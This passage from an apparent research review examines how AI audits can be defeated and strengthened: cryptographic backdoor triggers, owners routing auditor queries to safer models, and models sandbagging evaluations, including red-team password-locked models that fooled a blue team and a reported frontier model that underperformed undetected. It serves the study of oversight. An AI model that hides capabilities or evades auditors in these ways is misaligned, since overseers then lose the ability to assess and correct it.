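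### Triggers protected by cryptography

Someone who trains a model can plant a trigger that is far harder to find than a short password. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, do this with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to produce a valid signature for any message. The construction works with any classifier:

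1. Treat one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
2. Run the signature check alongside the original classifier.
3. If the signature is valid, replace the classifier's answer with any answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

Anyone with the secret key can turn an ordinary input into a trigger by changing a small part of it. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Reading the altered classifier's code doesn't help find one, although it might reveal that the classifier contains a signature check. One simple type of neural network can also be given a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and training data.

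The signature result assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. The result also assumes that the auditor has limited computing time, because an auditor with unlimited time could try every signature. If each message had one valid 128-bit signature, finding it would take about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average.

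An auditor who obtains a working trigger, for example from a captured attacker, can run it to prove that the backdoor exists. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that even many examples wouldn't help the auditor produce a new trigger. Blocking the known triggers therefore leaves the rest available to anyone with the key.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses a related idea to construct the most extreme gap between tests and deployment. It relies on a trapdoor function f, which is hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings (x, y), which is a trigger if f(y) = x. In tests, both strings are random, so a pair is a trigger with probability 2^−n. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor computes a matching y for every x, so every input is a trigger. In the terms used above, δ is 1 and ε is almost 0, so d is almost 1.

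Under the theorem, no efficient auditor without the trapdoor can tell the unsafe model from a safe one. The theorem holds only if the auditor can't compute f. An auditor who could compute it would pick any y, calculate x = f(y), and have a working trigger after one query. The paper acknowledges that this condition is essential.

The condition has to be stronger, because the auditor might find a valid pair without being able to compute f in general. In RSA, a trapdoor function, f raises y to a fixed power and takes the remainder after dividing by a large number. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) is a trigger for every key. An auditor who suspected RSA could find the backdoor with one query. The theorem therefore needs a function for which the auditor can't produce any valid pair. Secure signatures have this property by definition, even when everyone knows how to check them.

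### When the owner can change the answers

So far we have assumed that the same model answers every query. If the model's owner recognises the auditor's account and sends its queries to a safer model, the auditor learns nothing about the model that customers use. The account is in effect part of the input, and because no customer uses the auditor's account, d is 1. More queries don't help unless the auditor can make them look like a customer's.

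The owner could also switch models after the audit, as Yan and Zhang noted. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case, assuming the auditor knows which class of models the owner uses. The new model must belong to that class and match every answer already given, because the auditor could expose a mismatch by repeating a query.

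The property in question is demographic parity, measured by the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision. The auditor wants to limit how far the owner could change this difference by switching models. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the class includes every possible way of answering, the range that remains open is

2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried).

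After the auditor queries 10% of each group, the range is 1.8 out of a possible 2. The formula depends on how many people the auditor asks about in each group, but not on which ones, so no strategy, adaptive or not, can do better than choosing people at random within each group. The auditor learns nothing about anyone else from an answer about one person, because the owner can still choose every other answer.

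If a model has failed m tasks from a list of n, and its owner can replace it with any model that fails those same m tasks, the new model might succeed on all the remaining ones. With a list of 3,000 tasks, an auditor would need 2,970 queries to be sure that the new model succeeds on at most 1%. If the model can't be replaced, failures on all of 299 randomly chosen tasks are enough to rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

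The theorem covers models that make yes-or-no decisions about a finite set of people. The researchers also prove a lower limit on the remaining range for classes of models that can match any answers the auditor has seen while staying close to a chosen pattern on everyone else. This limit again depends only on how many people the auditor queried in each group.

In experiments on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of each, the range grew with the models' capacity to fit arbitrary answers. It came close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of the datasets. For simple linear models, the range was small on the larger datasets, so knowing that the owner uses a restricted class of models can help the auditor. An auditor who doesn't know the class has to allow for every possible function.

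A switch is harder to catch in a language model because its outputs vary from run to run, so a different answer to a repeated query doesn't prove that the owner has changed the model. The auditor would have to compare success rates before and after the suspected switch, which takes many runs of each query.

### How likely the worst cases are

These theorems describe models designed to defeat the auditor. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems don't imply typical trained models behave this way. Ordinary training may also be unable to produce the hardest triggers.

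*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result of this kind for backdoors that an attacker plants by adding examples to the training data. The model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs using only the labelled examples. If training succeeds, a defender with a similar set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. This kind of attack therefore can't plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples.

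Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models learned the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender trained on the same amount of data recovered it about as well. On the hard rule, the models memorised training examples, reaching 82–87% accuracy on them, but scored about 50% on new ones, no better than chance.

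This makes it less likely that ordinary training would produce a cryptographic trigger by accident. It doesn't rule out a malicious developer, who can write the trigger into the weights directly, and Kaneko cites earlier work that did so in a transformer. It also doesn't make every learnable trigger easy to find. A model can easily learn to respond to one fixed password, but if the password is a random 40-bit string, an auditor who has never seen it needs 5.5 × 10^11 guesses on average to find it. Kaneko's defender, by contrast, has labelled examples of triggers and the model's weights.

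A model that chooses to hide a capability has to rely on signs it can recognise, and it may make mistakes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Chaudhary looked at the questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly when the document encouraged high scores. On 78% of them, its written reasoning under the rewritten warning showed an intention to fail, but it still answered correctly. An auditor would need very few queries to catch a model that hides its knowledge this badly. Newer models may hide capabilities better. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed on evaluations without being detected.

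## What happened when auditors tried to detect sandbagging models?

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of a contest between two teams. A red team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbagging ones. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the contest, report that the blue team did worse than chance.

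### The auditing game

The blue team received five models and their scores on tasks in reasoning, coding, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. Two were password-locked, so they underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given each a feature that might look suspicious.

The red team had to prove that each lock hid a real capability. The password had to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one set of tasks, and the difference had to be statistically significant under McNemar's test on 100 questions. This test uses only the questions whose result changes when the password is present. If the password had no effect, a change from wrong to right would be as likely as a change from right to wrong. With fifteen changes from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, the p-value is 4%, so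 the lock would pass. With twenty and ten, the score also rises by 10 points, but the p-value is 10%, so the lock would fail.

The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when training was allowed. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each locked model and at most 50% to each honest one. The table gives the team's estimates.

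| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked: imitated a much smaller model on most tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Locked: underperformed only on hacking tasks | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Honest: overused double negatives | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Honest: switched languages while reasoning | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
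| Yew | Honest: a small model padded to look larger | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The scoring rule probably led the team to exaggerate its estimates, but overconfidence wasn't its only mistake. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

In the first phase, the team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The team also examined the models' internal activity, which pointed towards Cedar, but didn't trust that evidence enough to act on it.

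Reading transcripts had worked better in a practice game with five simpler models. In 40 person-hours, the team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. One practice model had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. Cedar had instead learned to reproduce the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, a real and much weaker model, gave to each possible next token, and the team found nothing suspicious in its answers. An earlier paper, *AI Sandbagging* (2025), reported only "mediocre success" at making a locked model imitate a weaker one.

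The prompting experiments misled the team. The team expected prompts to improve a sandbagging model more than an honest one, so it tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform. Honest models often improved just as much, and different models responded to different prompts. The one useful result was an 8-point gain for Oak on the 78 hacking tasks, or about six tasks. If Oak attempted each task once with and once without the prompt, six gains and no losses would be statistically significant, but seven gains and one loss would not.

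Asking the models to admit to sandbagging didn't work either. *Did you lie?* (2026) later asked the same models and several ordinary ones eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Cedar denied having a password lock. Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model the red team had used to make Cedar and Oak, falsely said yes to three of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B to six. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions.

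### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team trained the models on the tasks themselves. For each model and task set it tried, the team took one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem that the model had struggled with. It trained the model on that transcript repeatedly and kept the version that improved most on the whole set.

The method raised Cedar's scores above the level that its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try it on hacking tasks, so they missed Oak. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. One correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance in every sandbagging model.

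A gain this large takes few queries to confirm. If 35% of tasks change from failure to success and none change back, 28 tasks give a 95% chance of a significant result on McNemar's test. An 8-point gain, like the one Oak got from prompting, would take about 130 tasks.

Detection was difficult because honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points, so the lock didn't account for most of its 35-point gain. The gains on tic-tac-toe were even larger because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. More runs would measure each gain more precisely but wouldn't show whether the training had removed a lock or taught the model something.

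The reason for a model's earlier failures may not matter for a decision about release. If training on one example is enough to bring out a dangerous capability, the model is dangerous in the hands of anyone who can train it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still important, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

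The demonstration has to come from the right kind of task. Cedar sandbagged on nearly everything, and a single science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training on other tasks barely changed its hacking score, so the blue team lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%. An auditor who suspects selective sandbagging therefore needs a demonstration and test runs for every domain, and the number of test runs grows with the number of domains, as it does for ordinary elicitation.

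It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model that chooses to sandbag. Password-locked models have a fixed habit, which a little training may easily break. A model with a reason to hide its abilities could perform well whenever it recognised training and underperform elsewhere. However, such a model might have to reason about when and how to fail, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. The red team's models didn't need to reason this way because the team trained them directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. The method is also of limited practical use for open-ended work such as research, because nobody can write a perfect demonstration of it.

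The researchers warn that ten models across two games, and a single blue team, are too few to support detection rates or statistical guarantees. One correct answer in five is compatible with a true accuracy between 0.5% and 72%, and two in five with 5% to 85%. Even these wide ranges assume that the five models were a random sample of the models an auditor might meet, but the red team designed them to win. Training on a single demonstration succeeded on all four sandbagging models in the two games, which excludes only success rates below about 47%.

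### Why more questions wouldn't have caught Cedar

Extra queries would have helped the blue team with one of its problems, false positives. The team had to judge 21 combinations of a model and a set of tasks. Trying 17 kinds of prompt on each requires 357 comparisons. At 100 questions per comparison, that is 35,700 runs, not counting the runs without a special prompt. Even if no prompt had any effect, about 18 comparisons would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Larger samples and a stricter threshold would remove most of these.

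Cedar sandbagged by imitating Llama 3.1 8B, and Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. If the imitation were perfect, the two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, and any rule based on those answers would flag both equally often. The blue team cleared Cedar and flagged Yew, which was not sandbagging.

Imperfect imitation gives an auditor a small chance of telling Cedar from Yew. Suppose the total variation distance between their answers to each question is d. After m questions, any rule's probability of flagging Cedar can exceed its probability of flagging Yew by at most md. If d is 0.1%, 100 questions allow a difference of at most 10 percentage points. The auditor would also have to know which small differences indicate sandbagging, and an honest model from another developer would differ from Llama 3.1 8B by much more.

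Auditors needed a different input to expose Cedar. Its password was a string of special tokens that ordinary prompts never contain, so guessing it was hopeless. Oak's trigger was easier to find. Oak underperformed when its tool descriptions used the usual four-space indentation and performed normally when they used two spaces. An auditor could have unlocked it by happening to reformat those descriptions, but could also have run the hacking tasks a thousand times in the usual format without unlocking it.

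### Scores below chance

Auditors can also detect sandbagging when a model avoids right answers so often that it scores below chance, as GPT-4o-mini did in Chaudhary's arithmetic test. Psychologists use the same sign to catch patients who fake memory loss.

A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions gets 25 right on average. It has a 3.8% chance of getting 17 or fewer right and a 6.3% chance of getting 18 or fewer, so 17 is the highest score significantly below chance at the 5% level. The table shows how often this test would catch models with different true scores.

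| Model's true score | Chance that 100 questions catch it | Questions needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Almost 100% | About 30 |
| 10% | 99% | About 70 |
| 15% | 76% | About 170 |
| 20% | 27% | About 750 |
| 25% or more | At most 3.8% | No number is enough |

Auditors nearly always catch a model that aims to score 10%, but they never catch one that scores perhaps 40% by imitating a weaker but competent model, because that score is higher than guessing would give. Asking more questions only makes it clearer that the model is scoring above chance.

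The format of the questions also matters. If a model avoids the right answer every time, five wrong answers in a row are statistically significant when each question has two options. With four options it takes 11, and with ten it takes 29. The test can't work on a task such as breaking into a network, because a model that knows nothing already scores zero and a sandbagging model can't score lower.

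Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether models score below chance when a prompt tells them to underperform. Three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, giving 24,000 answers in all. Chance was 10%, and a score of 6% or less on 500 questions would have been clear evidence that a model was avoiding correct answers. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance under the instruction to underperform, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

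Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions. They were able to avoid right answers, because their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3% when the prompt told them to choose the least likely option. Apparently they didn't take the instruction to underperform as a request to choose wrong answers.

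The third model, Llama 3 8B, did underperform, but by favouring certain positions in the list of options. It chose E for 32% of the questions and F for 26%, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose answer was E, its score rose by 33 points.

In a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli tested whether the content of the options explained this. The same models answered 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and again with the options rotated. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% after rotation. After rotation, it got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

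The evidence for a fixed letter preference is strongest in the overall distribution of answers. Cacioli had also predicted that Llama would choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the individual questions, but it did so on only 37%.

An auditor needs few questions to find a preference this strong. If an honest model chooses each of ten letters equally often and a sandbagging one chooses some letter half the time, 21 questions give a 95% chance of detecting the sandbagging, even though the auditor doesn't know in advance which letter to watch. But only one of the three models behaved this way, and Cacioli doesn't know how often other unusual prompts would produce the same pattern in a model that isn't sandbagging. A more capable model could also spread its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

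### The same question asked in different ways

Another approach compares a model's answers to several versions of a question. In *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues reason that a model that lacks a capability will fail in the same way each time, whereas the failures of one that sandbags will sometimes vary. Their method, C³, turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how far apart the answers are. It needs only the model's outputs and no examples of sandbagging. They report that it gave a useful signal for models prompted to sandbag and for models trained to do so, including in cases where other black-box methods failed.

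*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports that comparing answers across contexts caught 67% of sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5% of honest behaviour. If these rates applied to whole models, and one model in ten sandbagged, the test would flag 67 sandbagging models and 45 honest ones out of 1,000, so about 60% of its warnings would be right. If one in 100 sandbagged, only about 12% would be right. Repeating the test would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes about the same models each time.

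That paper also shows that a detector's published accuracy can be misleading. A different detector, which looked for signs of deception in the answers, caught 89% of sandbagging when the sandbagging and honest answers came from different models, but 2% when both came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model was writing. Lin and colleagues recommend testing detectors on answers from the same model, controlling for whether the answers are correct, and checking that the detector doesn't distinguish between two honest models.

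The case for C³ depends on whether honest confusion is consistent, and other research gives reason for doubt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that models often miss a question as originally worded but answer a paraphrase correctly. In some cases, counting a question as known if any paraphrase succeeded raised a model's score by 30 percentage points. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put irrelevant sentences in front of questions from six benchmarks. Across the models they tested, answers that changed more were more likely to be wrong. The link was strong on arithmetic problems, with an AUROC of 0.92, and weak on high-school statistics, at 0.60. An honest but weak model gets many questions wrong, so it may look inconsistent for that reason alone.

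Measuring consistency also multiplies the number of runs. Wu, Jiang and Aragam collected 30 answers to each question in its original form and 30 more with sentences added to the question. At that rate, a 100-question test takes 6,000 runs.

A simpler version changes only whether the question looks like a test. *Playing Dumb* used 200 questions about dangerous biology, each written once in formal language and once as a casual message with informal spelling. A system prompt told three frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer wrongly if a question seemed to come from a laboratory's evaluation. Accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions. Without the instruction, the wording made little difference.

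An effect this large takes few queries to detect. If accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, about 27 questions in each form would give a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. But the experiment was a favourable case, because the system prompt told the models to react to the feature that the researchers varied. A model that failed every question about pathogens, however casual, would score equally badly on both versions. So would a model like Oak, whose trigger was the layout of its tool descriptions.

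Other researchers vary what the model believes about the user or the purpose of the test. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* compares scores on 494 questions, each worded once as if by a malicious user and once neutrally. It excludes a question if the model refuses either version, because a refusal is a different kind of failure. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses harmless data-analysis tasks with a note that success would show an ability to falsify research, and also trains the model on invented documents that support this claim. If the model then does worse, it has shown that it is willing to sandbag when it believes a test measures a dangerous capability, but the auditor still doesn't know which real tests it has failed on purpose.

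All these error rates may also be too optimistic. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that detectors that succeed against a fixed model can fail against one that someone has retrained to avoid them.

### Signs of sandbagging in frontier models

Current models can sandbag selectively when prompted to. In *AI sandbagging w Inspect*, an instruction to underperform on dangerous topics lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy by more than 25% on questions about biological and chemical weapons, but by only 1% and 4% on two general benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 sandbagged much less than the older Claude 3 Opus on biology and cybersecurity, but about as much on chemistry. The researchers could measure these drops because they also had each model's honest score, which an auditor of a real sandbagging model lacks.

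There is much less evidence that frontier models sandbag without being told to. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. This makes frequent or clumsy sandbagging unlikely in the activity Anthropic monitored. It is weaker evidence against sandbagging like Cedar's, which left nothing in the transcripts for the blue team to find.

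## What kinds of access reduce the count?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than inputs and outputs. It argues that a model has too many possible inputs for auditors to understand it from queries alone, so they have to guess which inputs matter and can miss jailbreaks and backdoors. It recommends two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

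Cen and Alur reply that black-box access is a workable minimum. It doesn't expose trade secrets, the same audit works on models with different designs, and an auditor can attribute the findings to the system itself. They agree that it isn't always sufficient, and suggest deciding what else the auditor needs based on the evidence the hypothesis test requires. Google went further in 2021, when it said while lobbying on the EU's AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

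The kind of access that helps depends on why the count is high. The table applies several kinds to examples from earlier sections, assuming each works perfectly.

| What the auditor gets | What it changes | Runs for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the model without refusal training | The success rate per run (p), if refusals block 99% of successes | From 998 to 9 |
| Fine-tuning that removes a password lock | The share of test inputs on which the capability shows (ε), from 1 in 10,000 to all | From 99,857 to 9 |
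| The one elicitation method that works | The number of methods to try (K), from 50 to 1 | From 450 to 9 |
| Test inputs that match real use | The distance between tests and use (d), if 5% of real inputs contain a trigger | From no sufficient number to 59 |

Some of these savings don't require seeing inside the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes using a version without refusal training, switching off safety filters and reading the model's written reasoning as black-box access. It classes token probabilities and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, which a developer can also offer through an API. Token probabilities can replace repeated sampling, but they are a risk for the developer because an outsider can use them to work out details of the model's architecture.

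### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Suppose one tries to recognise when an input is a trigger. Its sensitivity is the share of triggers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves unflagged. Let γ be the sum of the two minus 1, so that γ is 0 for a probe that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* states that an auditor can estimate the model's average harm in deployment to within a, with an error probability of at most η, from

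m ≥ (18/(γ²a²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from the deployment distribution and as many again from the test distribution. A probe with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has γ = 0.8. If a and η are both 0.05, the first factor is 11,250 and the logarithm is about 5.5, so the auditor needs about 62,000 inputs from each distribution.

The theorem about probes doesn't isolate the value of seeing inside the model, although the paper presents it as a way around its limits on black-box auditors. The theorem assumes that the auditor has plenty of deployment inputs, while the paper's bound for auditors who sample assumes that they have none. A black-box auditor with the same inputs could run the model on them, measure the harm each time and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 inputs are enough for the same accuracy and reliability.

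The proof also contains an error. The method uses the flagged and unflagged inputs to estimate the average harm of triggers and of other inputs separately, correcting for the probe's mistakes. But the correction ignores how many inputs fall into each group. Suppose triggers make up 10% of deployment inputs and always cause harm, other inputs never do, and the probe is the one above. The true average harm is 10%, but the paper's formula gives about 1.2%, even with unlimited data. If the formula is corrected to weight each group by its size, the probe's readings cancel out, leaving the plain average the black-box auditor would have used.

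An auditor can still save work by using a probe to choose which runs to complete. Suppose 0.1% of test inputs are triggers, the model always succeeds on them, and the auditor can apply the same probe to an input before a long agentic run begins. Triggers then make up about 0.9% of flagged inputs, so completing about 335 flagged runs gives a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 2,995 runs chosen at random. The auditor has to screen about 3,300 inputs to find that many flagged ones, so the probe reduces the number of full runs but not the number of inputs. The auditor also needs some known triggers to train the probe or measure its accuracy.

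A probe of this kind has nothing to flag if none of the inputs contains a trigger. Reading the model's mechanism could still help. The hidden-interval function takes more than 274 billion queries to rule out, but its circuit of about 120 gates stores both ends of the interval, and anyone who could read the circuit would find them. Nobody can read a language model's weights that easily, and even the full code of a model with a signature backdoor doesn't reveal a trigger.

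### Explanations returned with answers

Sometimes a model's owner can explain each answer without revealing the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries these explanations save when an auditor wants to know whether a model's answers depend on a particular feature, such as a lender's model using an applicant's home postcode, which can act as a proxy for race.

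Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the answers differ for 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs to test 299 pairs (598 queries) for a 95% chance of finding at least one pair whose answers differ. The table shows how the worst-case count changes with explanations.

| Model class | Explanation returned with each answer | Queries in the worst case |
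|---|---|---|
| Any | None | On the order of ln(1/η)/ε |
| Linear classifier with d features | The closest input that gets a different answer | 1 |
| Linear classifier with d features | A region around the input where the answer stays the same | On the order of d ln(1/ε), as for learning the classifier without explanations |
| Decision tree with V nodes | The path that the input took through the tree | On the order of V |

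One query is enough in the second row because a linear classifier separates its two answers with a flat boundary. The shortest route from an input to that boundary is perpendicular to it, so the route's direction gives the relative weights of all the features. If the closest input with a different answer has the same postcode, the postcode has zero weight and doesn't affect the model's answer.

The third row shows that a true explanation can be useless. The region may consist only of scaled copies of the input, and a linear classifier with no constant term gives all of those the same answer anyway. In experiments on standard datasets, typical regions were more informative and reduced the number of queries.

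These savings require the auditor to know the class of models and the owner to explain truthfully. A dishonest lender could return an input across the boundary that has the same postcode but isn't the closest. The auditor could query that input and confirm that it gets a different answer, but would still wrongly conclude that the postcode doesn't matter.

A language model belongs to neither of the classes with proven savings. Its written reasoning is the closest thing it has to an explanation, and Charnock and colleagues say it can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real lack of ability. Adaptive search is more useful when the auditor sees this reasoning as well as a pass or fail, but the reasoning may not be truthful.

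### What a developer can prove

If a developer gives the auditor a prompt that brings out a dangerous capability, the auditor can confirm it with one successful run, without trusting the developer. For example, a random 40-bit password takes 550 billion guesses on average to find, but only one query to check.

A developer has no comparable way to prove that a capability is absent. Suppose an honest developer whose model always fails sends the auditor some message as evidence. A dishonest developer whose model succeeds on 1% of tasks can send the same message. The auditor can tell the two models apart only by trying a task on which the second one succeeds. To have a 95% chance of doing so, the auditor needs 299 random tasks, the same number as without the message. Questioning the developer doesn't help either, because the dishonest developer can answer every question as the honest one would.

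For other properties, short proofs can greatly reduce the number of queries. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) describes a property of n-bit strings that a tester can check with a constant number of queries if it receives a proof whose length grows as log n. Without the proof, the number of queries grows as a power of n, with an exponent that can be close to 1. But Gur and Rothblum show that for some properties, even a proof as long as the object itself can't reduce the number of queries significantly.

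Developers sometimes offer statements that the auditor can't check. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI assured METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement might deter a company from hiding contrary evidence, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed by an auditor who distrusts the company.

### Checking the developer's own tests

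An auditor measuring how often a model succeeds can save many queries with help from an untrusted developer. *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) studies how to check claims about an object by reading only a small part of it and questioning an untrusted helper. *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum) looks for versions of these proofs in which an honest helper needs to do little more work than an ordinary tester.

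Couteau and colleagues apply the idea to AI models. In their simplest protocol, the developer does most of the runs and the auditor checks a sample. Suppose the auditor wants to know the success rate to within two percentage points:

1. After the developer has fixed the model, the two parties draw 18,445 tasks at random.
2. The developer runs all of them and reports each result.
3. The auditor picks 299 of the tasks at random, repeats those runs and rejects the report if any result differs.

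With at least 95% probability, the true success rate on the drawn tasks is within one point of the model's overall rate. When it is, a reported rate more than two points from the overall rate means that at least 1% of the reported results are false, and 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. The probability of accepting a report that far off is therefore at most 10%. An auditor working alone would need 3,745 runs for the same guarantee.

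The advantage grows with the accuracy required. For an accuracy of 0.2 points, the auditor needs 2,995 checks with the developer's help and about 374,000 runs without it. In general, if g is the gap between the rates to accept and the rates to reject, the developer's help cuts the auditor's work from the order of 1/g² to 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce it further, and that the two parties together must still do on the order of 1/g² runs.

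For rare capabilities the saving is smaller, because an auditor working alone needs fewer runs than the square suggests. An auditor working alone needs about 1,000 runs to tell a success rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. Even if the developer ran an unlimited number of tasks, the auditor would need about 300 checks. For a claim that the model never succeeds, there is no saving, as the argument about messages showed.

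The developer must report all its results before it learns which ones the auditor will check. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) makes a similar assumption for testing under an unknown distribution. The auditor must also be able to reproduce each run, so the developer would have to record any random choices the model made. Without that record, a rerun could differ from an honestly reported result, and the auditor would have to allow for such differences as it does when two graders disagree.

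One set of runs can serve many auditors. Couteau and colleagues suggest using a public random value, such as a future lottery result, to choose synthetic tasks, so that everyone can reconstruct the same list. The developer could support 20 claims about the same outputs with about 33,400 runs, less than twice the number for one claim. But if the tasks have to come from real users, the auditor must still collect on the order of 1/g² of them, even though it checks only a few of the results.

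A certificate based on synthetic tasks applies to real ones only if the two distributions are close. If the total variation distance between them is one percentage point, the overall success rate can differ by at most one point. Couteau and colleagues show that the guarantee for a small group of tasks is much weaker. If hacking tasks make up 5% of the synthetic distribution, the success rate on hacking tasks is guaranteed only to within 50 points.

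The protocol also doesn't detect sandbagging or poor elicitation. A developer who uses a weak prompt can truthfully report thousands of failures, and the auditor will reproduce every one.

### Replacing the attacker with a stronger one

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an argument for drawing conclusions about real use from failed tests. The evaluator replaces the person or model that might cause harm with a substitute that is at least as dangerous. If the substitute fails on 299 randomly chosen tasks, the evaluator can rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to every weaker attacker on those tasks, so the evaluator doesn't have to test each one separately.

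For human attackers, the assumption depends on how the red team's skill and labour compare with theirs. The post gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. The comparison would be much less convincing for a state's intelligence service. It also goes out of date as prompting and training methods improve. A developer can repeat the test if it keeps the model on its own servers. Once it releases the weights, it can't take the model back, and no red team can reproduce all future research.

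For a model that might be sandbagging, the substitute is the same model after training meant to remove the sandbagging. According to the post, this training should need few examples because "don't sandbag" is a simple rule. The training works only if the model sandbags on some of the training tasks and better performance is rewarded, and either condition can fail.

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains the model on five chosen at random. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the training set leaves out that task. If it sandbags on two, there is a 22% chance that the training set leaves out both. The post's example is a model that underperforms only on a test of colluding with other models, perhaps because that skill matters most to its plans.

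Human demonstrations can also teach a model to do worse than it could. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so copying the experts could make them weaker. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding a model for its own successful attempts, but a model could keep its best strategy from being rewarded by never trying it.

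The auditing game partly supports the assumption. Training on one demonstration produced a strong enough substitute when the demonstration came from the right domain, but researchers had planted the locks in those models.

The post also allows a developer to skip this training by arguing that the model is unlikely to sandbag. According to the post, models at the time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging. That is no longer safe to assume, since GPT-6 Astra underperformed in OpenAI's tests without being detected.

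### What outside auditors have been promised

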